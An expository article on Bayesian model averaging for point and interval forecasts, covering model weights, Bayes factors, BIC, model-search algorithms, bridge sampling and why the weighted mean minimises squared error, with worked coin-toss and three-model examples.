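# Bayesian model averaging for point and interval prediction

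## Forecasting when several models fit the data

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is a statistical method that combines the predictions of several models, weighting each model by its probability given the data, on the assumption that one of them is true. The forecast can be a single number or a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome. Economists use BMA to forecast growth and inflation, and medical statisticians have used it to predict how long patients will survive.

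Suppose an economist wants to forecast next year's growth in a country's output from thirty years of data. The economist tries several regressions, which are equations relating growth to other quantities such as interest rates, share prices or the previous year's growth. Several of them fit past growth about equally well, but the regression on interest rates forecasts 1 per cent growth next year and the regression on share prices forecasts 3 per cent.

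Analysts usually choose one model by some criterion, such as its fit to the data, and then draw every conclusion as if that model were true (Fragoso and Louzada Neto, 2015, *Bayesian model averaging*). Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, warn that this leads to over-confident inferences and to decisions that are riskier than the people making them realise.

Suppose the economist keeps the interest-rate regression and forecasts 1 per cent, with a range from −0.5 to 2.5. The range accounts for the yearly scatter of growth around the regression line and the uncertainty in estimating that line from thirty years of data. The forecast is overconfident because the range leaves out the chance that interest rates were the wrong variable to use. If the share-price regression is the right one, the best guess is 3 per cent, which lies outside the range. Choosing a single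 model can also be unstable, as Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) point out in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*. A few more years of data could change which regression is chosen, and the forecast would jump from 1 to 3 per cent.

Models can disagree much more than this. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, describes work by Durlauf and colleagues on whether capital punishment deters murder. They built 20 models that differed in the form of the equation, the explanatory variables, the treatment of differences between states and the handling of records with no murders. The estimated number of lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9, so even the sign depended on the model. An analyst who reported only one model and its margin of error could have left readers unaware of that range.

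Steel grants that picking one model may be the right strategy when the question is which model is true and the analyst knows that the true one is among the candidates. But a forecaster wants to predict something like next year's growth, which is the same quantity whichever regression is correct. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to commit to one of them.

### What a single model supplies

A *model* here means a family of probability distributions for the data, and a *parameter* is a number that helps pick out one member of the family. In the interest-rate regression, growth equals a constant plus a coefficient times the interest rate plus a random error that follows a bell curve. The parameters are the constant, the coefficient and the variance of the error.

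Bayesian statistics uses probabilities to describe uncertainty about parameters. The *prior* is the distribution a forecaster assigns to the parameters before seeing the data. The *likelihood* is the probability (or probability density) of the observed data at particular parameter values, so values that fit the data well have a high likelihood. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior and the likelihood, then rescales the product so that the total probability is one. The result is the *posterior*, the distribution of the parameters given the data.

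Forecasters mostly care about the next observation and only indirectly about parameters. They therefore need the *predictive distribution*, which is the distribution of a future observation given the data. Under one model, they get it by averaging the forecasts at each possible parameter value, using the posterior as weights.

Suppose a coin lands heads with the same unknown probability θ on every toss, and the prior treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If ten tosses give seven heads, the likelihood is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which peaks at 0.7. Because the prior is flat, the posterior has the same shape. Averaging θ over the posterior gives (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.67, as the probability of heads on the next toss. Using only the best-fitting value of θ would give 0.70. The average is lower because more of the posterior lies below 0.7 than above it.

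When the quantity is a number, such as a growth rate, the predictive distribution can supply both point and interval forecasts. A *predictive interval* is a range that contains a stated share of the distribution, such as 90 per cent. The natural candidate for a point forecast is the *posterior predictive mean*, the mean of the predictive distribution. Statisticians often judge point forecasts by *squared error*, the square of the difference between forecast and outcome, so a miss of two percentage points counts four times as much as a miss of one.

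### How the candidates differ

The *candidate set* is the list of models over which the forecaster averages. The most familiar difference between these models is in their predictors, as when one regression uses interest rates and another uses share prices. Models can also differ in their lags, meaning how far back the predictors reach. One may relate growth to last year's interest rate, and another to the rates of the last three years. They can differ in functional form, as when one equation is a straight line and another uses logarithms. They can also differ in the distribution of the error. Two regressions may give the same central forecast but differ mainly in their intervals, because one has a bell-curve error and the other an error that allows more extreme years.

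With k possible predictors, each either included or left out, there are 2^k possible regressions, even before varying the lags or the functional form. Steel mentions a widely used data set on economic growth in 72 countries with 41 potential predictors, which gives about 2.2 trillion regressions. Other sets of candidate models are small by design, like the 20 models of capital punishment.

Bayesian model averaging accounts for uncertainty only among the models in the candidate set, so the choice of that set already decides a good deal. A model left out contributes nothing to the average, however good it might have been. Steel therefore advises that, where published papers disagree because they use different predictors and functional forms, the set should include all of those forms and a wide choice of the predictors.

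### Averaging over parameters, then over models

Write D for the data, y_new for the future observation and M_1 to M_K for the K models in the candidate set. The BMA forecast is

p(y_new | D) = Σ_k p(y_new | D, M_k) p(M_k | D)

where the vertical bar means "given" and the sum runs over all the models. The first factor in each term is the predictive distribution under model M_k. The second is the *posterior model probability*, the probability of M_k given the data, on the assumption that one model in the candidate set is true. These probabilities add up to one. They depend on how probable each model was beforehand and on how well it predicted the data, averaged over its prior.

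Steel points out that the formula averages at two levels. The sum over models is the visible one. The other sits inside the first factor, which is itself an average over the parameters θ_k of model M_k:

p(y_new | D, M_k) = ∫ p(y_new | θ_k, D, M_k) p(θ_k | D, M_k) dθ_k

This step turned seven heads in ten tosses into a predicted probability of 0.67. The inner average is an integral because parameters usually vary continuously. The outer average runs over a list of models, so it is a sum.

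The coin shows both levels at work if a second model joins the first. Under the new model the coin is exactly fair, so there is no parameter to average over and the forecast is 0.50. Suppose the two models were equally probable before the tosses. After seven heads in ten, the fair coin has a posterior model probability of 0.56 and the coin of unknown bias has 0.44. The combined probability of heads on the next toss is

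0.56 × 0.50 + 0.44 × 0.67 ≈ 0.57

A forecaster who kept only the more probable model would forecast 0.50, and would discard a rival that is nearly as probable.

The same arithmetic gives a point forecast for a quantity like growth. Clyde and George (2004), in *Model Uncertainty*, write the mean of the combined distribution as the weighted mean of the models' own means:

E(y_new | D) = Σ_k E(y_new | D, M_k) p(M_k | D)

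If the priors are right and the true model is in the candidate set, no point forecast has a lower expected squared error than the model-averaged mean. But if two regressions forecast 1 and 3 per cent, the combined distribution may have two peaks, and the mean can fall between them, at a value that is not especially likely under either regression.

Clyde and George explain what the formula assumes by treating the data as the result of three random draws. The first picks a model from the candidate set using the prior model probabilities, the second picks parameter values from that model's prior, and the third produces the data. The posterior model probability of M_k is then the probability, given the data, that the first draw picked M_k. BMA needs no principle beyond ordinary Bayesian inference, because the forecaster averages over the unknown model just as over an unknown regression coefficient.

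Some statisticians, such as Yao and colleagues, would ideally replace the list of separate models with one larger model that contains them as special cases. They accept that such a model can take a lot of thought and computing, and that simpler tools that work with separately fitted models are still useful.

### Whether the true process is on the list

In the three-stage picture, the first draw can only pick a model from the candidate set. Whether real data could have arisen that way depends on the problem. Statisticians distinguish three cases, using a classification that Yao and colleagues take from Bernardo and Smith's textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994) and later work.

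In the **M-closed** setting, one of the candidate models is the true process, but the forecaster does not know which. This is exactly the case when a teacher simulates data from one of five regressions, then gives students the data and the list of regressions.

In the **M-complete** setting, the true process is not among the candidate models, but the forecaster can specify it. For example, a hydrologist may trust a detailed physical simulation of a river that takes days to run, but need a flood forecast within the hour. The hydrologist averages a few simple regressions instead. Yao and colleagues give ease of computation and communication as reasons for working with the simpler models.

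In the **M-open** setting, the true process is outside the set of models and nobody can specify it. National economic growth is an example, because it results from the decisions of millions of people and firms, and no economist could write down the full process, even in principle. Steel considers this the more realistic setting for economic modelling in general.

*Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that researchers do not entirely agree on the definitions of M-complete and M-open. Steel uses only two categories and applies "M-open" to every case in which the true model is missing from the set, including the hydrologist's.

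Conventional BMA belongs to the M-closed setting, in which one of the candidate models is assumed to be true, as *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) stresses, and the default settings of the available software reflect that. An economist who uses it to forecast growth must therefore explain what it means to give a model a 30 per cent probability of being true when she is sure that it is false. Steel interprets the prior probabilities as beliefs about which models would be "useful proxies for" the real process. That seems a sensible way to choose a prior, but it doesn't change how the weights are calculated, and when no candidate is true they still tend to concentrate on a single model as data accumulate.

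### From combined forecasts to model probabilities

Forecasters were combining predictions before they had a practical way to compute the probability of a model. Clemen (1989) notes in *Combining forecasts* that many consider *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969) to be the founding work. Bates and Granger took two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and showed that a composite could have a lower mean squared error than either. They based the weights on the past errors of the two forecasts. These weights were not probabilities, and neither forecast had to be true for the method to work. The economist Graham Elliott compares the idea to choosing an investment portfolio based on how much each holding varies and how far the holdings vary together.

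Edward Leamer introduced the Bayesian version, averaging with posterior model probabilities, in his book *Specification Searches* (1978). It was hard to use for some years because, according to Fragoso and Louzada Neto, most of the necessary probabilities could be obtained only for linear regressions with very particular priors. In *Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods for combining models and forecasts*, Min and Zellner (1993) compared forecasts of growth in eighteen countries from 1973 to 1987, using regressions with fixed coefficients and regressions whose coefficients drift over time. They chose between the two sets of forecasts each year using posterior odds, the ratio of two models' posterior probabilities.

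Summing over every combination of predictors is often impractical. *Bayesian Model Averaging for Linear Regression Models* (Raftery, Madigan and Hoeting, 1997) offers two alternatives to the full sum. The first keeps only the models that the data support reasonably well compared with the best one. The second runs a simulated random walk through the candidate models, designed to visit each in proportion to its posterior probability.

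Two years later Hoeting and colleagues published the tutorial that brought these methods together, with worked examples and a list of software. One example predicts men's body fat from 13 simple measurements, which give 8,192 possible regressions. *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006) reports that the most probable regression had 14 per cent of the posterior probability and the top ten together had 57 per cent.

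## How the data set each model's weight

A forecaster finds a figure like the 14 per cent for the leading body-fat regression by applying Bayes' theorem to whole models. If model M_k has a prior probability of p(M_k), its weight is

p(M_k | D) = p(D | M_k) p(M_k) / Σ_j p(D | M_j) p(M_j)

The factor p(D | M_k) is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability (or density) a model gave to the observed data, averaged over its prior for its parameters:

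p(D | M_k) = ∫ p(D | θ_k, M_k) p(θ_k | M_k) dθ_k

The fair-coin model has no parameter to average over, so the probability of the observed sequence of seven heads in ten tosses is 1/1024. Under the model with unknown bias, the probability is the average of θ⁷(1 − θ)³ over all values of θ, which is 1/1320. With equal prior probabilities for the models, these two numbers produce the weights of 0.56 and 0.44. At the best-fitting bias, 0.7, the sequence has a probability of about 1/450, more than twice its probability under the fair-coin model. But the prior on θ also covers values such as 0.1 and 0.2, which make seven heads very unlikely and lower the average.

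Dividing the formula for one model by the formula for another removes the shared denominator:

p(M_1 | D) / p(M_2 | D) = [p(D | M_1) / p(D | M_2)] × [p(M_1) / p(M_2)]

The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the *Bayes factor*. Multiplying the prior odds between the models by this factor gives the posterior odds. For the fair coin against the coin of unknown bias, it is 1320/1024, or about 1.3. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, traces part of the name to Alan Turing, who called the ratio the "factor" in his wartime codebreaking. Mattei also cites Lavine and Schervish's warning that a Bayes factor measures a change in the odds, not the odds themselves. A Bayes factor of 20 in favour of a model with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 still leaves odds of 50 to 1 against it.

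### The weight as a forecasting record

The integral makes the marginal likelihood look like a measure of fit. The multiplication rule for probabilities gives the same quantity in a form that is more useful to a forecaster:

p(D | M_k) = p(y_1 | M_k) × p(y_2 | y_1, M_k) × … × p(y_n | y_1, …, y_{n−1}, M_k)

Each factor is a one-step-ahead predictive density. The forecaster predicts the first observation from the prior alone and records the predictive density at the value that occurred. The forecaster then updates the parameter distribution, predicts the second observation, and repeats these steps to the end of the data. The logarithm of each recorded density is called a *log score*. The logarithm of the product is the sum of these scores, so the model with the highest total has the highest marginal likelihood.

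If the first three tosses of the coin are tails, heads, heads, the model of unknown bias gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 2/4 in turn, which multiply to 1/12. If they are heads, heads, tails, the probabilities are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, and the product is again 1/12. The fair-coin model gives 1/8 for either order. Fong and Holmes (2019) prove in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that, within a broad class of scoring rules, only the log score gives the same total in every order when the order of the data carries no information.

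The statistician Philip Dawid developed this way of judging models in the 1980s and called it *prequential*, from "predictive" and "sequential". *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* compares it with cross-validation, in which an analyst repeatedly holds out part of the data and predicts it from the rest. The prequential approach predicts each outcome exactly once, using only the data that came before it.

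The two are still closely related. Suppose an analyst holds out p of the n observations, predicts them from the rest, and averages the log score per observation over every possible choice of the p observations. Fong and Holmes show that adding up these averages for p = 1, 2, …, n gives exactly the log marginal likelihood. When p = n, the model predicts with no training data, and a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5 per cent of the available data. A model whose prior predicts the first few observations badly can therefore lose weight, even if the model predicts well once it has more data.

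Small differences in predictive density also compound across observations, so the weights often concentrate on a few models. If one model's predictive density is 5 per cent lower than its rival's at each of 100 observations, the Bayes factor against it is about 170.

### Why needless parameters lower the weight

Adding a parameter to a model can never worsen its best fit, but it usually makes the early forecasts more spread out. Mattei illustrates this with a single observation x. Under the simple model, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The larger model replaces the fixed mean with an unknown mean θ, which has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance s². The larger model always fits at least as well, because θ can equal x, but its predictive distribution for x has variance 1 + s².

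If s² = 3 and x = 0.5, the density of x is 0.35 under the simple model and only 0.19 under the larger model, because the larger model spreads its probability over a wider range. If x = 3 instead, the density is 0.004 under the simple model and 0.065 under the larger one. For this s², the simple model has the higher marginal likelihood whenever x is within about 1.36 of zero.

More data make the estimate of the extra parameter more precise, so the parameter lowers the log score of each new forecast by less. In well-behaved models, a needless parameter lowers the expected log score of the i-th forecast by roughly 1/(2i). These losses add up to about ½ log n over n observations, plus a constant that depends on the prior.

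Fong and Holmes simulated 100 observations from a straight line with a slope of 0.5 and an error variance of 1, then compared a constant, a straight line and a quadratic. With a prior variance of 1 on each coefficient other than the intercept, the log marginal likelihoods were −158.8, −156.3 and −157.8. The constant, which left out the slope, scored about 2.6 lower than the straight line, and the quadratic, which added an unnecessary term, scored about 1.5 lower. When they trained the models on half the data and scored them on the other half, the quadratic was only about 0.2 behind the straight line. The other 1.3 or so of the gap came from forecasts based on fewer than 50 observations.

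This result does not require adding a penalty for complexity. The implicit penalty depends on the prior, and a very wide prior can make it arbitrarily large.

### Three models, A, B and C

Suppose a forecaster has three models, A, B and C, for the same quantity and gives each a prior probability of one third. Their log marginal likelihoods are −100.0, −100.7 and −101.8. Only the differences between these values affect the weights. The absolute values mean little because they depend on the data's units. Relative to model A, the marginal likelihoods are 1 for A, e^−0.7 ≈ 0.50 for B and e^−1.8 ≈ 0.17 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 1.66, gives the posterior model probabilities.

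| Model | Log marginal likelihood | Relative to A | Weight | Predictive mean | Predictive standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100.0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | −100.7 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.5 |
| C | −101.8 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.5 |

Each model's predictive distribution for the next observation is normal, with the mean and standard deviation in the table. The Bayes factor for A against B is about 2, and for A against C about 6. A is therefore the most probable model, but B and C together have 40 per cent of the posterior probability, and only C gives much probability to values near 6.

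### The BIC approximation

For most models the integral over the parameters has no exact solution. A common shortcut starts from the fact that, with plenty of data, the likelihood has a narrow peak shaped like a bell curve. The integral is then roughly the height of the peak times its width in each direction. The width in each direction shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so each parameter takes ½ log n off the logarithm. Keeping only the terms that grow with n gives

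log p(D | M_k) ≈ log p(D | θ̂_k, M_k) − (d_k/2) log n

where θ̂_k is the best-fitting parameter value and d_k is the number of parameters. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, is −2 times the right-hand side. The approximate weights are therefore

p(M_k | D) ≈ exp(−BIC_k/2) p(M_k) / Σ_j exp(−BIC_j/2) p(M_j)

Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, recommend BIC as a rough approximation that is easy to use and does not require evaluating prior distributions. For the ten coin tosses, BIC gives the fair coin a weight of 0.58, and the exact weight is 0.56. The two are close because the terms that BIC leaves out happen to add up to only 0.14 on the log scale.

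Those terms generally don't shrink as data accumulate. Mattei explains that the error in the log marginal likelihood stays roughly constant, so a BIC-based Bayes factor can be wrong by a fixed factor however large the sample. This matters little when the evidence for one model is overwhelming, but for models as close as A and B, an error of 0.7 would be enough to erase the difference. The error does shrink, at the rate 1/√n, if the analyst's prior carries about as much information as one observation (a *unit information prior*).

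The bell-curve argument also requires the best-fitting parameter value to lie inside the parameter space, not on its edge. A variance estimated at zero, for example, lies on the edge. It must also be possible to distinguish different parameter values using the data. This requires an invertible Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak. Mattei lists mixture models, hidden Markov models and deep neural networks among the models that violate this second condition.

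*Prior based Bayesian information criterion* (2019) also raises the question of what n is. Suppose an analyst has test results for 50 pupils in each of 20 schools. A parameter that describes differences between pupils plausibly has an n of 1,000, but 20 is more sensible for one that describes differences between schools. Using 20 instead of 1,000 for the school parameter lowers its penalty from 3.5 to 1.5, which changes the Bayes factor about sevenfold.

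### An exact formula for linear regression

Linear regression is an exception, because a convenient prior makes the integral exact. Write the model as y = α + Xβ + ε, where α is the intercept, X holds the predictors with their means subtracted, β holds their coefficients, and the errors ε are normal with variance σ². Arnold Zellner's *g-prior* gives the coefficients a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix

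g σ² (XᵀX)⁻¹

Without the g, this is the covariance matrix of the ordinary least-squares estimates, so g sets how wide the prior is compared with the uncertainty in those estimates. Porwal and Raftery (2022), in *Effect of Model Space Priors on Statistical Inference with Model Uncertainty*, interpret n/g as the number of observations the prior is equivalent to. Setting g = n gives a unit information prior. The posterior mean of the coefficients is the least-squares estimate multiplied by g/(1 + g), so a small g pulls the estimates strongly towards zero.

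The intercept and σ appear in every model, and analysts usually give them an *improper* prior, a flat or nearly flat function whose integral is infinite. Steel explains that this is harmless here because an improper prior is defined only up to an arbitrary constant, which cancels when every model contains it. The constant would not cancel for coefficients that only some models have, so β needs a proper prior.

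Integrating out β, α and σ in turn gives the Bayes factor for a regression against the model with only an intercept:

BF = (1 + g)^((n−k−1)/2) / (1 + g(1 − R²))^((n−1)/2)

k is the number of predictors in this regression, and R² is the share of the variance of y that the regression explains. A better fit raises R² and shrinks the denominator. Each added predictor divides the numerator by √(1 + g).

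Suppose n = g = 100. A regression with two predictors and an R² of 0.20 has a Bayes factor of about 550 against the intercept-only model. Adding a third predictor that raises R² to 0.21 reduces the Bayes factor to about 100. The predictor would have to raise R² to nearly 0.24 to keep the Bayes factor from falling. With R² held fixed, each added predictor lowers the log Bayes factor by ½ log 101, or 2.31, almost the same as the BIC penalty of ½ log 100. Steel notes that log Bayes factors with g = n behave like BIC in large samples.

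### Searching through millions of regressions

The closed form makes each regression quick to evaluate, but 20 candidate predictors give about a million possible regressions, and 30 give just over a billion.

Computing every model is still the safest method where possible, since it leaves no search error, and the number of models that can be computed has grown. Makieła (2026), in *Model Uncertainty under Non-Gaussian Errors*, worked with stochastic frontier models, which economists use to measure efficiency and which are regressions with a skewed error term. These have no closed form, so Makieła first ranked every combination of predictors by the BIC of an ordinary regression, then evaluated only the best few thousand with the slower model. With 30 candidate predictors, this took 31.5 minutes on a desktop computer with a 32-core processor. In a test with 20 candidates, the shortcut took 39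 seconds and the full calculation 73 minutes, with virtually identical results. The ranking can still miss relevant models when data are scarce, so Makieła advises keeping a longer list then.

Memory ran short at around 32 candidates, and beyond that the forecaster has to settle for part of the list. Even if the results fitted in memory, the growth data, with 41 candidates, would take about 45 days to process at the same speed.

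**Occam's window** is the usual name for keeping only the models whose probability is close enough to that of the best one. A typical rule drops any model less than one-twentieth as probable as the best. A stricter version also drops a model if a simpler one nested inside it is more probable. In the running example, C is one-sixth as probable as A, so the one-twentieth rule would keep it. Many improbable models can matter together. In the body-fat example, the 8,182 regressions outside the ten best held 43 per cent of the probability. The search for the best models can also fail. Steel reports that Crespo Cuaresma compared a common search method, leaps and bounds, with a random sampler and got rather different results, apparently because leaps and bounds had not explored enough of the models.

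**MC3**, short for Markov chain Monte Carlo model composition, is the random walk through the candidate models that Raftery and colleagues used. It works as follows:

1. Start at any model, such as the one with only an intercept.
2. Pick one candidate predictor at random. Propose adding it if the current model lacks it, or removing it if the current model has it.
3. Multiply the proposed model's marginal likelihood by its prior probability, and divide by the same product for the current model.
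4. If the ratio is at least one, move to the proposed model. If it is less than one, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay.
5. Record the model where the walk now stands, counting a stay as another visit, and return to step 2.

To see why this works, suppose that A and C differed by one predictor. The walk would always accept a proposed move from C to A, but would accept a move from A to C with probability 0.17. Moves in the two directions are equally frequent when the walk spends six times as long at A as at C. This matches the ratio of their posterior probabilities without requiring the sum over all models.

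This balance holds in the long run, and a real walk may be too short to reach it. Correlated predictors often cause this problem. If a regression needs one of two similar measures of inflation, the walk can only get from one to the other through a regression with both or neither. When those regressions are improbable, the walk rarely switches between the two measures. Porwal and Raftery therefore add moves that swap an included predictor for an excluded one. They ran 10,000 steps for each data set. One data set, on Boston house prices, had 103 candidate predictors, so the walk could visit only a tiny fraction of the possible regressions.

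MC3 also wastes most of its proposals when there are very many candidate predictors. If good models contain 10 predictors out of 1,000, 99 per cent of proposals are additions, and MC3 rejects nearly all of them. Lamnisos and colleagues' sampler first chooses whether to add, delete or swap predictors, and it can change several at once. Steel reports that a later version, which tunes the size of these changes as it runs, was almost 30 times as efficient as MC3 on a problem with 1,224 genes and 62 observations. Makieła points out that a single walk is also hard to spread over many processors, because each step depends on the one before.

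### Turning a search into weights

After the walk, the forecaster can estimate the weights in two ways. The forecaster can use visit frequencies, so a model visited in 6 per cent of the steps gets a weight of 0.06. Alternatively, the forecaster can multiply the exact marginal likelihood of each distinct model visited by its prior probability, then divide each product by the sum of the products for those models.

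Visit frequencies are noisy, especially for models with few visits. Renormalised probabilities get the ratios between the visited models exactly right, but they give zero weight to every model the search missed and so overstate the weights of the others. If a search found A and B but not C, the weights of A and B would rise from 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.67 and 0.33, and the forecast would lose its support for values near 6. Steel cites García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito, who compared the two methods and found that visit frequencies can be more precise because the search procedure can bias the renormalised probabilities.

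Fernández and colleagues suggest checking that the two sets of estimates are highly correlated. A low correlation shows that the walk was too short, but a high one does not guarantee that it was long enough. The estimates can also agree when the walk gets stuck in one group of models and misses a better group elsewhere.

Bayesian adaptive sampling (BAS), from Clyde and colleagues, avoids repeat visits by sampling models without replacement. It arranges the models as a tree with a branch for including or excluding each predictor, and uses estimated inclusion probabilities to choose a path. After sampling each model, it subtracts that model's probability from the tree and rescales the rest. It also updates the inclusion probabilities as it finds which predictors appear in good models. BAS enumerates every model if it runs long enough. When it stops earlier, visit counts can't serve as weights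 because every count is one, so the forecaster has to renormalise over the sampled models and accept the bias. Poor early estimates of the inclusion probabilities increase that bias by steering the sampler away from good models.

### When there is no closed form

All these methods need a marginal likelihood for each model they visit. Outside linear regression, the obvious way to estimate it, averaging the likelihood over parameter values drawn from the prior, tends to fail when there are many parameters. Almost every draw then has a negligible likelihood, so a few draws dominate the average.

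*Bridge sampling* uses draws from two distributions instead. The first is the posterior, which analysts usually sample anyway to fit the model. The second is a distribution q with a known density, such as a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the posterior draws. The marginal likelihood is then

p(D | M) = E_q[h(θ) p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M)] / E_post[h(θ) q(θ)]

where E_q is an average over draws from q and E_post is an average over draws from the posterior. The *bridge function* h gives weight to parameter values that both distributions cover. The identity holds for any suitable h, but the most accurate choice depends on the marginal likelihood itself. The analyst therefore starts with a guess, computes an estimate, puts it back into h, and repeats until the answer settles. *Insufficient Gibbs Sampling* (2023) notes that Meng and Wong first used the method to estimate a Bayes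 factor directly, with the posteriors of the two competing models as the two distributions.

*A Tutorial on Bridge Sampling* (2017) recommends bridge sampling for a limited set of models, each of which may have many parameters. It is much less practical for a million regressions, since every model requires its own set of posterior draws. The estimate becomes unreliable if q and the posterior barely overlap, or if the posterior has several peaks and the draws have missed one. Errors in the estimate directly affect the weights. If an analyst overestimated B's log marginal likelihood by 0.7, B's weight would rise from 0.30 to 0.46 and A's would fall from 0.60 to 0.46.

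## Why the best squared-error forecast is the weighted mean

After computing the model weights, a forecaster has a full distribution for the next observation, but a finance ministry or hospital manager usually wants one number. If the penalty is the square of the forecast error, the best number is the posterior predictive mean. The proof first shows that the mean is the best squared-error forecast for any distribution, then that the mean of the combined distribution is the weighted mean of the models' own means.

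### The proof

Let a be the forecast and m the mean of the predictive distribution. The miss, y_new − a, equals (y_new − m) + (m − a). Squaring it gives

(y_new − a)² = (y_new − m)² + 2(m − a)(y_new − m) + (m − a)²

Now average each term over the predictive distribution. The first becomes the predictive variance. The middle term vanishes, because m − a is a fixed number and y_new − m averages zero. The last term doesn't depend on y_new at all, so it stays as it is. Therefore

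E[(y_new − a)² | D] = Var(y_new | D) + (a − m)²

The variance does not depend on the forecast a. The other term is zero when a = m and positive for every other a, so the mean is the only forecast that minimises the expected squared error. This result requires only a finite variance, so the distribution need not be bell-shaped or have a single peak. A forecast one unit from the mean adds 1 to the expected squared error, and a forecast two units away adds 4.

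The second step uses the law of total expectation, by which an overall mean is the average of the means of the separate cases, weighted by their probabilities. If 40 per cent of a school's pupils average 170 cm in height and the other 60 per cent average 150 cm, the whole school averages 158 cm. Here the cases are the models and the weights are their posterior probabilities, which gives Clyde and George's formula for the mean of the combined distribution.

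In BMA the weights follow from Bayes' theorem before anyone specifies a loss, so forecasters with different losses use the same weights. The forecaster does not choose the weights to make the error small. Steel contrasts this with frequentist model averaging, in which analysts often choose the weights so that the resulting estimates behave well over repeated samples.

Kaplan (2021), in *On the Quantification of Model Uncertainty*, treats the same result as a decision problem, in which the forecast is an action and the future observation is the unknown state of the world. Kaplan assumes that the true model is in the candidate set only in the second step. The first step holds for any predictive distribution the forecaster accepts.

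### The forecast from models A, B and C

In the running example the models' means are 2, 3 and 6, and the weights are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The forecast is

0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.7

Each model has a predictive standard deviation of 0.5, so even a forecaster who knew the true model would face an expected squared error of 0.25. If A is true, a forecast of 2.7 has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.7², or 0.74. The error is 0.34 if B is true and 11.14 if C is true. Weighting these by the model probabilities gives an overall expected squared error of 1.66. The same calculation works for any other forecast.

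| Forecast | Value | If A is true | If B is true | If C is true | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMA mean | 2.7 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 11.14 | 1.66 |
| A's mean | 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 16.25 | 2.15 |
| B's mean | 3 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 9.25 | 1.75 |
| C's mean | 6 | 16.25 | 9.25 | 0.25 | 12.55 |
| Equal weights | 3.67 | 3.03 | 0.69 | 5.69 | 2.59 |

A is the most probable model, twice as probable as B, but B's mean is the best single-model forecast because 3 is closer than 2 to the weighted mean of 2.7. With only two candidates, the more probable model always has the better forecast, as Kaplan notes, following Clyde and Iversen, because the weighted mean lies nearer to the forecast with the larger weight. Without C, the weights of A and B would be 0.67 and 0.33, and the weighted mean would be 2.33, which is closer to A's mean. C has a probability of only 0.1, but its mean is distant enough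 to move the weighted mean past 2.5, the midpoint between A's and B's means.

C also accounts for about two thirds of the expected squared error of 2.7, because squaring magnifies large misses. Equal weights would halve the loss if C is true, which might appeal to a forecaster who fears C most, but they would quadruple the loss if A is true, and A is six times as probable.

*Bayesian averaging of computer models with domain discrepancies* (2019), written for nuclear physics, expresses the gain from averaging in another way. The expected squared error of the averaged forecast is a weighted combination of the errors of the individual forecasts, minus a correction. In the running example, the models' own expected errors have a weighted average of

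0.6 × 2.15 + 0.3 × 1.75 + 0.1 × 12.55 = 3.07

This is what a forecaster would face after drawing one model at random, according to the posterior probabilities, and using its mean. The correction is 1.41, the weighted average of the squared distances between the models' means and 2.7. Averaging therefore reduces the expected error most when plausible models disagree, and not at all when they all give the same forecast. The comparison covers only models in the average, so, as the paper points out, it doesn't show how BMA would do against a model left out.

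### Choosing one model for repeated use

For a single prediction there is little reason to pick one model, since the average is available and better. But a clinic that predicts recovery times may have to choose one short list of measurements to take from every patient. Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal predictive model selection*, asked which single regression is best when constraints like this rule out averaging and the forecaster will use the chosen model for many different values of the predictors.

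By the proof above, the best single regression is the one whose forecasts are closest to the BMA forecasts, in average squared distance over the future values of the predictors. Barbieri and Berger had hoped to find conditions under which this regression was the most probable model. To their surprise, every optimality theorem they could prove was for a different model, which they named the *median probability model*.

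To find it, the forecaster first computes each predictor's *posterior inclusion probability*, the total probability of all the models that contain it. The median probability model contains every predictor whose inclusion probability is at least one half. In the simplest case, the extra expected loss from using one model instead of the average is

R = Σ_i q_i b_i² (l_i − p_i)²

where b_i is the estimated coefficient of predictor i in the regression with all the predictors, q_i is the average square of that predictor in future cases, p_i is its inclusion probability, and l_i is 1 if the chosen model includes it and 0 if not. Averaging multiplies the coefficient by p_i, because the models without the predictor contribute a coefficient of zero. A single model must use either the full coefficient or zero. The full coefficient is closer when p_i is above one half, so the best choice is to round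 each p_i to 0 or 1.

The theorem holds only under strong conditions. The predictors must be uncorrelated in the future cases, and leaving one out must not change the estimated coefficients of the others. The candidate set must also contain the model that the rounding produces, which is guaranteed if the set includes every combination of predictors.

A second version covers nested models, such as polynomials of increasing degree, and allows the predictors to be correlated. It requires future predictor values to resemble those in the data. It also requires each model's estimates to be the least-squares estimates multiplied by the same factor in every model, as they are under a g-prior with a single g. The forecaster adds up the model probabilities, starting with the smallest model, and stops at the model where the total reaches one half, which is the median that gives the model its name.

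Barbieri and Berger also tried the rule on Hald's data, where the theorem does not apply. This textbook set has 13 observations and four correlated predictors, which give 16 possible regressions. The most probable regression used the first two predictors and had a probability of 0.28. The four inclusion probabilities were 0.95, 0.73, 0.43 and 0.55, so the median probability model also included the fourth predictor, whose probability exceeded one half. This model had a probability of only 0.19, but its extra loss relative to averaging was 0.18, the lowest of the 16 models, compared with 8.19 for the most probable model.

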